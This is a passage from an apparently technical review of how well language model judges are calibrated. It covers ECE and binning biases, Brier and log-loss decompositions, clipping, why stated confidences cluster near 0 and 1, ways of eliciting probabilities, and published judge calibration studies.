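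As with reliability diagrams, some papers calculate ECE from the judge's confidence in its own verdict instead of *p*, and this can hide errors. Suppose 90% of the answers given 0.8 are correct, and 30% of those given 0.2 are. Both probabilities are 10 points too low, so the ECE is 0.1. But the judge is 80% confident in every verdict, and it is right 90% of the time when it accepts an answer and 70% of the time when it rejects one. If it accepts and rejects equally often, its overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE on confidence is 0.

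### Bins, and what gets lost inside them

Grouping by exact value works when a judge uses only a few values, as models that write their probability as text often do. Igoe and colleagues found fewer than 100 distinct values in a set of 13,056 responses per model. Probabilities read from a model's output distribution can all be different, so they need to be grouped into bins, and *p*ₖ becomes the average probability in each bin.

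*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can hide opposite errors. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might contain 50 cases with a probability of 0.62, of which 39 are correct, and 50 with a probability of 0.78, of which 31 are correct. The average probability and the fraction correct are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every probability in it is off by 16 points.

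Binning can also stop the three terms from adding up to the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that this happens when probabilities vary within a bin. Adding the within-bin variance of the probabilities and subtracting twice their within-bin covariance with the outcomes makes the sum equal the Brier score again.

Grouping the discerning judge's four values into two bins, split at 0.5, shows the effect. The upper bin has an average probability of 0.8 and 80% correct answers, and the lower bin has 0.2 and 20%. The three terms then give 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 instead of the true Brier score of 0.1344. Adding the within-bin variance, 0.0256, and subtracting twice the covariance, 0.0512, gives the true score, since 0.16 + 0.0256 − 0.0512 = 0.1344.

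Stephenson and colleagues found the same thing in 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature. The true Brier score was 0.19, and with few bins the three terms added up to as much as 25% more. They prefer to count the leftover as part of resolution, which in the example restores the discerning judge's full resolution of 0.1156. Siegert calculates the terms as differences between scores, which puts the leftover into reliability instead. In the example, the reliability term would then be −0.0256, because recalibrating with two bins worsens this judge's score. In such cases, Siegert leaves the judge as it is and records a reliability term of 0. Published terms from binned scores therefore depend on the convention used as well as the number of bins, and a paper should state both.

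### Small samples make good judges look miscalibrated

Using more bins loses less information but leaves fewer cases in each, so the observed frequencies vary more by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated judge will rarely have an ECE of 0 on a real test set, because ECE takes the absolute value of each deviation and so counts chance deviations as error.

All three judges are perfectly calibrated, but their ECE would still be above zero on small samples. If each judge assessed many fresh batches of 100 answers, with its groups staying the same size, its ECE would average about 0.040 for the base-rate judge, 0.045 for the softened judge and 0.052 for the discerning judge. The discerning judge's average would be higher than the softened judge's because its groups are smaller. On small samples, ECE therefore makes the most informative judge look the worst calibrated.

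In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate the bias in the squared version of ECE, which corresponds to the reliability term. For a calibrated judge whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with *K* equal bins and *n* cases, the expected estimate is about *K*/(6*n*). Because the judge is calibrated, this estimate is entirely noise. With ten bins and 100 cases it is 0.017, three quarters of the extreme judge's reliability term. With 1,000 cases the estimate falls to 0.0017.

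Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, find that the usual formulas overestimate the reliability term, underestimate the uncertainty term, and can err in either direction on resolution. They offer a version with smaller biases and show that no unbiased one exists. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that these biases make recalibration look more useful than it will be on new cases. If every case has a different probability and forms its own group, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the recalibrated judge appears perfect.

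*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects a language model's ECE by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from a dataset of 771 cases. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 cases to 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure is too low because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 cases overlap heavily. A standard correction suggests that the standard deviation across fresh samples of 500 would be about 0.013.

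### How many labels does a stable estimate need?

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of labels needed for binned ECE grows with the number of bins divided by the square of the tolerated error. Halving the tolerated error therefore requires four times as many labels.

The rule doesn't include a number, but we can make a rough estimate. Estimating the frequency in one bin to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a true rate of 80%, takes about 250 cases. Ten equally full bins would need about 2,500. An overall ECE needs fewer because errors in different bins partly average out, but a trustworthy reliability diagram needs the full number. Judges also tend to fill some bins much more than others. The 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test set would not be enough for even one bin.

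There are several rules for choosing the number of bins. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proposal to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as many cases would mean twice as many bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This makes sense if higher confidence does go with higher accuracy, which still has to be shown for a new judge.

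Chatterjee and Barber estimate calibration error without bins. They sort the cases by probability, take the error *y* − *p* for each, multiply each error by the next and average the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same probability, so a real calibration gap pushes both errors in the same direction and their product tends to be positive. Chance errors are independent, so their products average out to zero. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

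In their tests on simulated data and on models that classify product reviews, this method gave more accurate estimates than binning. But they also show that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate for continuous scores without assuming something about how smoothly the calibration gap changes.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) turn Siegert's reading into an estimator in *V-ECE*. They fit a correction to some of the cases and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. An imperfect correction recovers only part of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average instead of too high.

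They tested the new method on data built from real classifiers, with outcomes redrawn so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for variants of the new method. The typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. The older methods were better at ranking models by absolute error. The classifiers were for tabular data and many were already well calibrated, so these figures may not apply to language model judges that are badly overconfident.

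Comparing two judges by their total Brier score takes far fewer labels than estimating calibration, if both judges assess the same answers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends subtracting one model's squared error from the other's on each question and resampling the questions to get an interval, because this removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. In the four-judge example, this method needs about 165 answers for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between the discerning judge and the softened one. If each judge assessed its own random set, the comparison would need about 1,100 answers per judge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov similarly find that it takes about 350 questions to detect a forecaster's advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market.

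### Log loss

The other common proper score is *log loss*, the mean of −ln(*p*) when the answer is correct and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is wrong. In other words, it is the negative logarithm of whatever probability the judge gave to the truth. Lower is better. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which makes every figure about 44% larger.)

A judge that believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected log loss of −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). This exceeds the expected loss of an honest report by

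*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so log loss is strictly proper too.

Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three terms. For log loss, *D* replaces the squared distance:

log loss = Σ *w*ₖ*D*(*q*ₖ, *p*ₖ) − Σ *w*ₖ*D*(*q*ₖ, *b*) + [−*b* ln *b* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*)].

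The part in square brackets is the uncertainty term, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when half the answers are correct. Siegert's method of subtracting scores gives the same terms without the formula.

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.640 |
| Softened | 0 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Discerning | 0 | 0.282 | 0.693 | 0.411 |

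Log loss ranks the judges in the same order as the Brier score, but the extreme judge's score is much closer to the bottom. Its overconfidence cancels nearly three quarters of its resolution on log loss, compared with a quarter on the Brier score.

### When the two scores disagree

If the extreme judge gives 0.99 and 0.01 instead, with the same verdicts, its Brier score rises to 0.196, which is still better than the base-rate judge's 0.25. Its log loss rises to 0.929, which is worse than the base-rate judge's 0.693. The two scores therefore rank the judges in opposite orders, even though both are proper.

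The difference comes from the 20 wrong verdicts. The squared error of a wrong verdict cannot exceed 1 and is already 0.90 at a stated confidence of 0.95, so more confidence adds little. The log loss of a wrong verdict is 3.0 at 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, and it keeps growing. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the log loss passes 0.693 at a confidence of about 0.964, while the Brier score never passes 0.25. A judge that gives only 0 and 1 has a Brier score equal to its error rate, which here is 0.20.

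The Brier score and log loss both amount to averages of the loss from decisions made at different thresholds. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) sets out this result for a wide class of loss functions. Log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it is the more relevant score if someone will treat 0.99 and 0.999 differently, for instance by letting an agent run a command unsupervised only at the higher figure. If nobody will act on that difference, a judge's log loss may depend mostly on distinctions that don't affect any decision.

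### Infinite penalties and clipping

If a judge gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens, its log loss on that case is infinite, since −ln 0 is infinite. One such case makes the average infinite, however good the judge is on the others. Prati and Johari (2026) therefore treat log loss as a boundary case in their general account of calibration measures, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. The problem is practical for language model judges, because a model that writes its confidence as a whole percentage can't report a value between 99% and 100%.

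The usual solution is *clipping*, which means moving every probability below some small value ε up to ε, and every probability above 1 − ε down to 1 − ε. The result then depends heavily on ε. Compare the softened judge with a new one that always gives 0 or 1 and is right 90% of the time:

| Clipping value ε | Log loss of the certain judge | Log loss of the softened judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.500 |
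| 0.001 | 0.692 | 0.500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.382 | 0.500 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.454 | 0.500 |

The certain judge beats the base-rate judge on log loss at the first clipping value and loses at all the others. At 0.001 the two are about level, and at 10⁻¹⁵ the certain judge is five times worse, although neither judge's answers have changed. With clipping at 10⁻¹⁵, two errors made with certainty in 100 cases give a log loss of 0.69, the same as answering 0.5 every time. On the Brier score, which needs no clipping, the certain judge wins by 0.10 to 0.16.

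A log loss is therefore hard to interpret without its clipping value ε, and losses from two papers that clip differently may not be comparable. If a paper also reports how many probabilities the clipping changed and how many of those verdicts were wrong, readers can recompute the score for another ε. A large ε also removes the incentive to report honestly when the judge is nearly certain. With ε at 0.01, a judge that believes 0.99 gets the same score for reporting 0.99 as for reporting 1.

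## Why do judges' stated confidences cluster near 0 and 1?

Log loss penalizes near-certain mistakes heavily, and language models make many of them. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), the model Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in a hard multiple-choice test, but got fewer than half of them right.

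Gemma rated its own answers, as did the models in most research on this subject. A judge rates answers that another model wrote, so these results are only indirect evidence about judges. Fewer studies have tested judges, but they show similar clustering.

### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for a number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) prompts the judge to add a confidence score, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, between two tags so that a program can find it. This *verbalized confidence* is available from any model because it needs only the text of the reply.

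Another way is to read the *token probability* of the verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the judge must answer with just "A" or "B", the experimenter reads the two probabilities at that step and computes

*p* = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The division removes any probability assigned to other words. This method doesn't lengthen the reply, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

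Repeated sampling needs only the judge's text output. The experimenter asks the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and *p* is the share of runs that chose A. With four runs, *p* can take only five values, and every run adds to the cost. A variant averages the numbers the judge writes in each run.

The judge can also write a distribution, giving each option a probability so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, this amounts to stating the probability that A is right.

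*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared versions of all four, using Qwen3-32B to sort texts into categories. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of the answer alone.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | Cost | Share on five commonest values | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
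| Written number | No | 1.7 | 92% | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Token probability | Yes | 1.0 | 0% | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| Share of four samples | No | 4.0 | 100% | 0.573 | 0.296 |
| Mean of four written numbers | No | 6.8 | 45% | 0.678 | 0.238 |
| Written probabilities for top two options | No | 2.3 | 93% | 0.689 | 0.202 |

Writing a probability for each of two options gave the best AUROC and ECE, although the values were as concentrated as those from writing a single number. Drawing four samples did worst. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, likewise found that with few samples, agreement between them is worse than written confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

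Comparisons between written numbers and token probabilities are sensitive to the prompt, because a token probability depends on all the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt before them. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token probabilities' AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, passing the written numbers' 0.70. In a multiple-choice format, which is closer to a judge choosing between A and B, the effect on ECE was small for four of the five models. It would still be sensible to measure a judge's token probabilities under the exact prompt it will use.

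### Coarse values, high confidence and two-ended probabilities

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right in 85% of the cases where it gave that rating.

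"Clustering" can mean several things here, and they are easy to confuse.

A judge's values are *coarse* if it uses only a few different ones. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. Coarse values are not necessarily overconfident. The softened judge in the four-judge example gives only 0.8 and 0.2 but is perfectly calibrated.

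A judge has *high confidence* if its confidence in its verdicts is mostly near the top of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which most written confidences fell between 80% and 100%.

A judge's probabilities are *two-ended* if *p*, the probability that a particular answer is correct, is usually close to 0 or close to 1. High confidence produces this pattern by arithmetic alone, because a judge that rejects an answer with confidence 0.95 is giving it a *p* of 0.05. Suppose that a judge accepts half of 100 answers, and that its confidence has the same distribution whether it accepts or rejects:

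| Confidence in the verdict | Verdicts | Accepted, so *p* is | Rejected, so *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0.95 (30 answers) | 0.05 (30 answers) |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.90 (15 answers) | 0.10 (15 answers) |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0.85 (5 answers) | 0.15 (5 answers) |

For the same verdicts, a histogram of confidence has one peak, near 1, while a histogram of *p* has two, with nothing between 0.15 and 0.85. If the judge accepted nearly everything, *p* would also have only one peak.

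Probabilities can cluster near 0 and 1 even when they aren't limited to a few values. Landesberg also read GPT-5's token probabilities when the model chose the better of two responses, A or B. Token probabilities can take almost any value, but most of these were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

A very good judge of easy cases should be nearly certain most of the time, so confidences near 0 and 1 are a fault only when they don't match the outcomes. GPT-5 was overconfident at both extremes. When its token probability for A averaged 0.98, A was the better response 61% of the time, and when it averaged 0.03, A was better 31% of the time.

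### Would a different scale help?

Dai and Wang tested confidence scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They scored how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to a benchmark for how well it could have done. A score of 1 means that no information is lost. All seven models tested did best on the 0–20 scale. The gain over the 0–100 scale was small for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95) and largest for an older model, Llama-3-8B (from 0.71 to 0.79).

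A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five between 0 and 100, so a model that rounds to the nearest five loses little precision by switching from 0–100 to 0–20. But the two models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined still clustered on the 0–20 scale, putting more than two thirds of the probability on multiples of five (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20).

Less conventional scales worked badly. When the instructions made 60 the lowest possible confidence, the models' ratings still clustered near 100, and their scores on the same measure fell sharply (GPT-5.2's to 0.69). On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 77% of the time, although only a fifth of the available numbers are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings were well outside the range.

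The case for the 0–20 scale needs independent confirmation because some of the paper's figures contradict each other. According to its accuracy tables, Gemini gave the maximum score of 100 to about 60% of its wrong answers. No right answer can score higher than those, so Gemini's AUROC can be at most about 0.62, but the paper reports 0.79. The evidence for clustering is stronger. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values on a set of film reviews and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

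Making the scale finer does not solve this either. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score each response in a pair separately and took the most likely score for each. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale.

### What causes the clustering?

Dai and Wang attribute the round numbers to how often such numbers appear in training text. As evidence, they report that the token probability of round numbers correlates strongly with how often the models write them. But models pick their numbers from those probabilities, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Counting numbers in the training text would be a better test. Their frequency there is a plausible explanation for why the values are coarse, but it doesn't explain why models favour 90, 95 and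 100 over 50 or 70.

Training from human feedback could explain why judges' stated confidences cluster near 0 and 1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, after tuning to follow instructions, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Jhang cites a theoretical argument that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting doubt. These are reasons to suspect the training, but high confidence in tuned models shows only that the problem exists after training. A proper test would compare the same model before and after training.

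Training on human feedback may also affect written confidence and token probabilities differently. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an earlier finding that models trained this way write confidences that are too high, yet these can be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

There is clearer evidence that reasoning before the verdict makes token probabilities more extreme. Suppose that 70% of the explanations a judge might write would favour A and 30% would favour B. If *r* is an explanation, the judge's overall probability for A is

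P(A) = Σ P(*r*) × P(A | *r*),

which here is about 0.7. But once the judge has written one explanation, the verdict more or less follows from it, and the token probability of A is close to 1 or close to 0. The uncertainty was about which explanation the judge would write, and by then it has written one. Repeated sampling can recover the 0.7, because each run produces a new explanation.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as judges, in three formats and on two benchmarks. In all 12 comparisons, the judge's probabilities over possible verdicts or scores were less spread out with an explanation than without one. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

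However, confidences can cluster near 0 and 1 even when the judge doesn't explain its answer. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 answered with just a letter, and its token probabilities still clustered at both ends. Dai and Wang's models worked through mathematics problems step by step but answered general-knowledge questions directly, and the three numbers they gave most often were only two to four percentage points more common on the mathematics problems.

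### Does stated confidence measure correctness at all?

The confidence a model states may not really be an estimate of whether it is right. To test this, Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". If the rating were simply an estimate of correctness, one might expect it to predict that choice about as well as it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

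A model could also produce that gap if its ratings were honest but noisy estimates of correctness and it withheld every answer it rated below some threshold. So Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the token probability could predict. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

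This is good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer. But the analysis assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether an answer is correct, which is doubtful for reasoning models. The experiment also didn't test whether this readiness pushes the ratings towards 100.

Kim and Kang came closer to a judge's task by inserting an answer into the model's reply and having the model write only the confidence. The models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave correct answers only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. They gave both answers equal confidence in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer more confidence in 22%. When the inserted answer came from another question and was obviously the wrong kind, their confidence averaged 18%. So the models lowered their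 confidence for absurd answers but mostly not for plausible mistakes, which are what an overseer most needs to catch.

One reason may be that merely mentioning a claim makes a model more inclined to believe it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about an actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions and, for each question, added up its confidence in competing answers. The total was higher on average for the questions it got wrong, but it should have been lower if the model recognised its own ignorance.

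These possible causes are compatible, and some account for different patterns. Habits in which numbers judges use would make their stated confidences coarse, writing explanations would make token probabilities extreme, and suggestibility would raise confidence in wrong answers. The evidence is most direct for the effect of writing explanations, because Wang and colleagues changed only whether the judge wrote one.

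### What clustering does to the measures

Clustering can reduce a judge's resolution. Suppose the discerning judge from the four-judge example had the same information but wrote 0.95 whenever it accepted an answer and 0.05 whenever it rejected one. Its output would be identical to the extreme judge's, and its AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.80. Replacing 0.95 and 0.05 with other values could not restore the lost resolution.

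Clustered scores produce ties in rankings. When GPT-5 scored responses separately in Landesberg's study, 66.5% of the pairs it was supposed to rank had equal scores. This happened mainly because GPT-5 gave a few scores most of the time, not because there were only 20 different scores. If it had used all 20 equally often, two unrelated responses would have tied only 5% of the time.

The judge could often identify the better of two responses that it had scored equally. Landesberg took pairs with equal scores where one response was better according to the reference labels, and asked GPT-5 to compare the two directly. It nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices matched the labels.

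Tied confidences also leave few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold discarded 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

Researchers often summarize such results with the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Merdjanovska and colleagues show that joining the few available points with straight lines gives a method credit for thresholds that nobody can set. When they drew steps instead, repeated sampling fell from first to last among five methods.

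Clustering leaves most ECE bins empty or nearly empty, so the result depends mainly on one or two bins and on where their edges fall. GPT-5.2's ECE on the general-knowledge questions was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of cases. For Gemini, 68% of ratings were 100, and these were 21 points too high, which accounts for 0.14 of its ECE of 0.15. Grouping by exact value avoids arbitrary edges, but the rare values will have too few cases to support firm conclusions.

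Extreme confidences affect log loss more than other metrics. About 14% of Gemini's answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 100%, and each of these has an infinite loss. Clipping confidences to between 0.001 and 0.999 makes the loss finite, but these answers alone still add 0.99 to Gemini's average log loss. If Gemini had stated 78%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its average log loss would have been 0.53.

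### Better ways of asking

One remedy uses the token probabilities of the digits. If a model writes "95", it may have given substantial probability to starting with an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore replace each digit with its average, weighted by probability:

confidence = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*).

For example, suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The confidence is then 87 + 4 = 91 instead of 95. (This is an approximation, because the units probabilities are those that follow the tens digit the model actually wrote. The formula also has no place for 100.)

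The method takes no more computation than asking for the number, but it needs access to token probabilities. On the film reviews, it raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630 and reduced the share of answers that had to be discarded to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%. Averaged over the four datasets, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the method makes the confidence values less coarse without reducing overconfidence.

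Breaking ties can still help a judge that compares responses. Wang and colleagues found that the probability-weighted average score beat the single most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored each response separately without writing an explanation, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the response people preferred from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs that were tied on the most likely score. Llama gained only 3.1 points when it wrote an explanation first, because there was less spread in its score probabilities to average over. But the smaller judges often needed an explanation to choose directly between two responses, so dropping it isn't always wise.

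Asking about a fixed answer instead of the verdict also helps. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that A was better than B, its stated probabilities were more spread out than its token probabilities. The average gap between probability and observed frequency was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages count every bin equally. Weighting by the number of cases would probably widen the difference, because most of the token probabilities were in the two end bins, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37.

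Jhang asked models how likely a statement about a scene was, before and after giving them a new piece of information. The models wrote five possible probabilities with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. In all 15 setups, this reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most setups, it also made the models respond less to the new information. The statements had no known correct probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether the less extreme numbers were better calibrated.

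Wang and Stengel-Eskin address overconfidence more directly, by comparing an answer with alternatives that the model itself generates. The model rates each one in a separate call, and the method divides its confidence in the original answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in all the answers).

If a model gives its answer a confidence of 0.9 and two alternatives 0.05 each, the total is 1 and the answer's confidence stays at 0.9. If it gives the alternatives 0.8 and 0.3, the total is 2, and dividing by it lowers the answer's confidence to 0.45. A separate model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. The full method then averages the result with the fraction of repeated samples that give the same answer.

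Across several models, the full method's ECE was on average 0.099 lower than the next best method's on one set of factual questions and 0.092 lower on another. It also did better with ten calls to the model than repeated sampling did with 100. It improved calibration much more than weighting digits did, but used much more compute.

A debate already supplies the alternative answers. The judge could rate each one separately, and if it gave 0.9 to both, scaling the ratings to sum to 1 would reduce each to 0.5. For a gate, the only alternative to the claim that a command is safe is the claim that it is unsafe, so the comparison provides much less information.

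## How well calibrated are language model judges in practice?

Most published figures on models' confidence come from models rating their own answers. Only a few studies have measured calibration when a model judges someone else's work, and they use such different tasks and scores that their results don't combine into one number.

### Choosing between two responses

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The study first appeared in August 2025, so its judges predate the models released in 2026. It measured a judge's confidence in its choice in three ways: a written number from 0 to 100, the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority and, for eight of the models,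 the token probability of the verdict. Here are seven of the judges, with accuracy and Brier score taken from the written numbers:

| Judge | Accuracy | Brier | ECE, written number | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.13 | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.185 | – |
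| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.24 | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.29 | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.40 | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.45 | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |

Ten of the 14 judges had a Brier score above 0.25, so they did worse than answering 50% every time. A harder baseline keeps each judge's verdicts but replaces every stated confidence with that judge's overall accuracy. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored better than this baseline.

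Written numbers had a lower ECE than token probabilities for six of the eight models, and a lower ECE than repeated runs for nine of the 14. Neither method reliably improved on asking for a number.

The ECE figures say less about the judges' self-knowledge than they seem to. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE recovers the average confidence. For 13 of the 14 judges, the sum is between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. The judges were about equally confident and differed mainly in how often they were right. (*Calibration* and *accuracy* are easier to tell apart in work that reports ranking, proper scores and calibration separately, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) does in its audit of judges across domains.)

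The accuracies are also a problem, because four judges were right 42% of the time or less, when guessing should give 50%. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it the most accurate of the 14 judges. The paper doesn't explain this, but a verdict may have counted as right only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Guessing would then score about 25%. The study would also be comparing confidence in one verdict with success on two, which would make every judge look more overconfident than it was.

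Tian and colleagues also had one model read all the judges' verdicts and explanations before making its own choice. With Qwen3 in this role, accuracy rose to 86.3% and ECE fell to 0.064. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE rose to 0.441. A plain majority vote did better than GPT-4o, with 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.108.

### The TH-Score

The same paper proposes a new measure, the TH-Score, for people who act only on a judge's most confident verdicts. It is

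TH = (*e*^(*a* − 0.5) − 1) × *s*,

where *s* is the percentage of cases in which the judge's confidence is above 90% or below 10%, and *a* is its accuracy on those cases. The two cut-offs are adjustable. A judge gets a high score by being very confident often and usually being right when it is.

The TH-Score is meant to expose overconfidence, but it is not a proper scoring rule, so a judge can score higher by overstating its confidence. In the earlier four-judge example, the extreme judge ranks first with a TH-Score of 35.0, although it is 95% confident in every verdict and right only 80% of the time. The discerning judge gets 29.2 because only half its verdicts are above the cut-off. The softened judge is perfectly calibrated but gets 0 because it never states more than 80% confidence. It could raise its score to 35.0 by writing 95% where it believes 80%.

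The formula also handles low confidence backwards. A calibrated judge should be right in fewer than 10% of the cases where its confidence is below 10%, and this would reduce its TH-Score. (On a choice between two responses such confidences shouldn't occur, because the judge would do better to pick the other response.)

Most of the published values are also about half what the formula gives. GPT-4.1, for example, was right in 83.5% of the 38% of cases that counted, which gives 15.1, but the paper reports 7.55. Two of the paper's tables also swap the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Reporting *a* and *s* themselves would be simpler for someone with a fixed cut-off of 90%.

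### Judging one answer at a time

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a more typical judging task. The models read a question and a supplied answer, then stated their confidence that the answer was correct. About half the answers were deliberate fabrications from the HaluEval dataset. After the researchers removed unusable responses, 1,790 cases remained, of which 52% were correct.

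The researchers measured overconfidence on this task by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average stated probability. The models were overconfident in this sense, which means that they were too lenient and believed too many answers. Leniency is a fault in an overseer because it lets fabrications through, but it is different from being too sure of one's verdicts. The extreme judge from the four-judge example would look perfect on this measure.

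### Are stronger models better calibrated?

On JudgeBench, the more accurate judges had lower calibration error, but that could simply be because they were right more often. The result doesn't show whether stronger models are better at recognising their own errors, and most of the evidence on this comes from models answering questions rather than judging answers.

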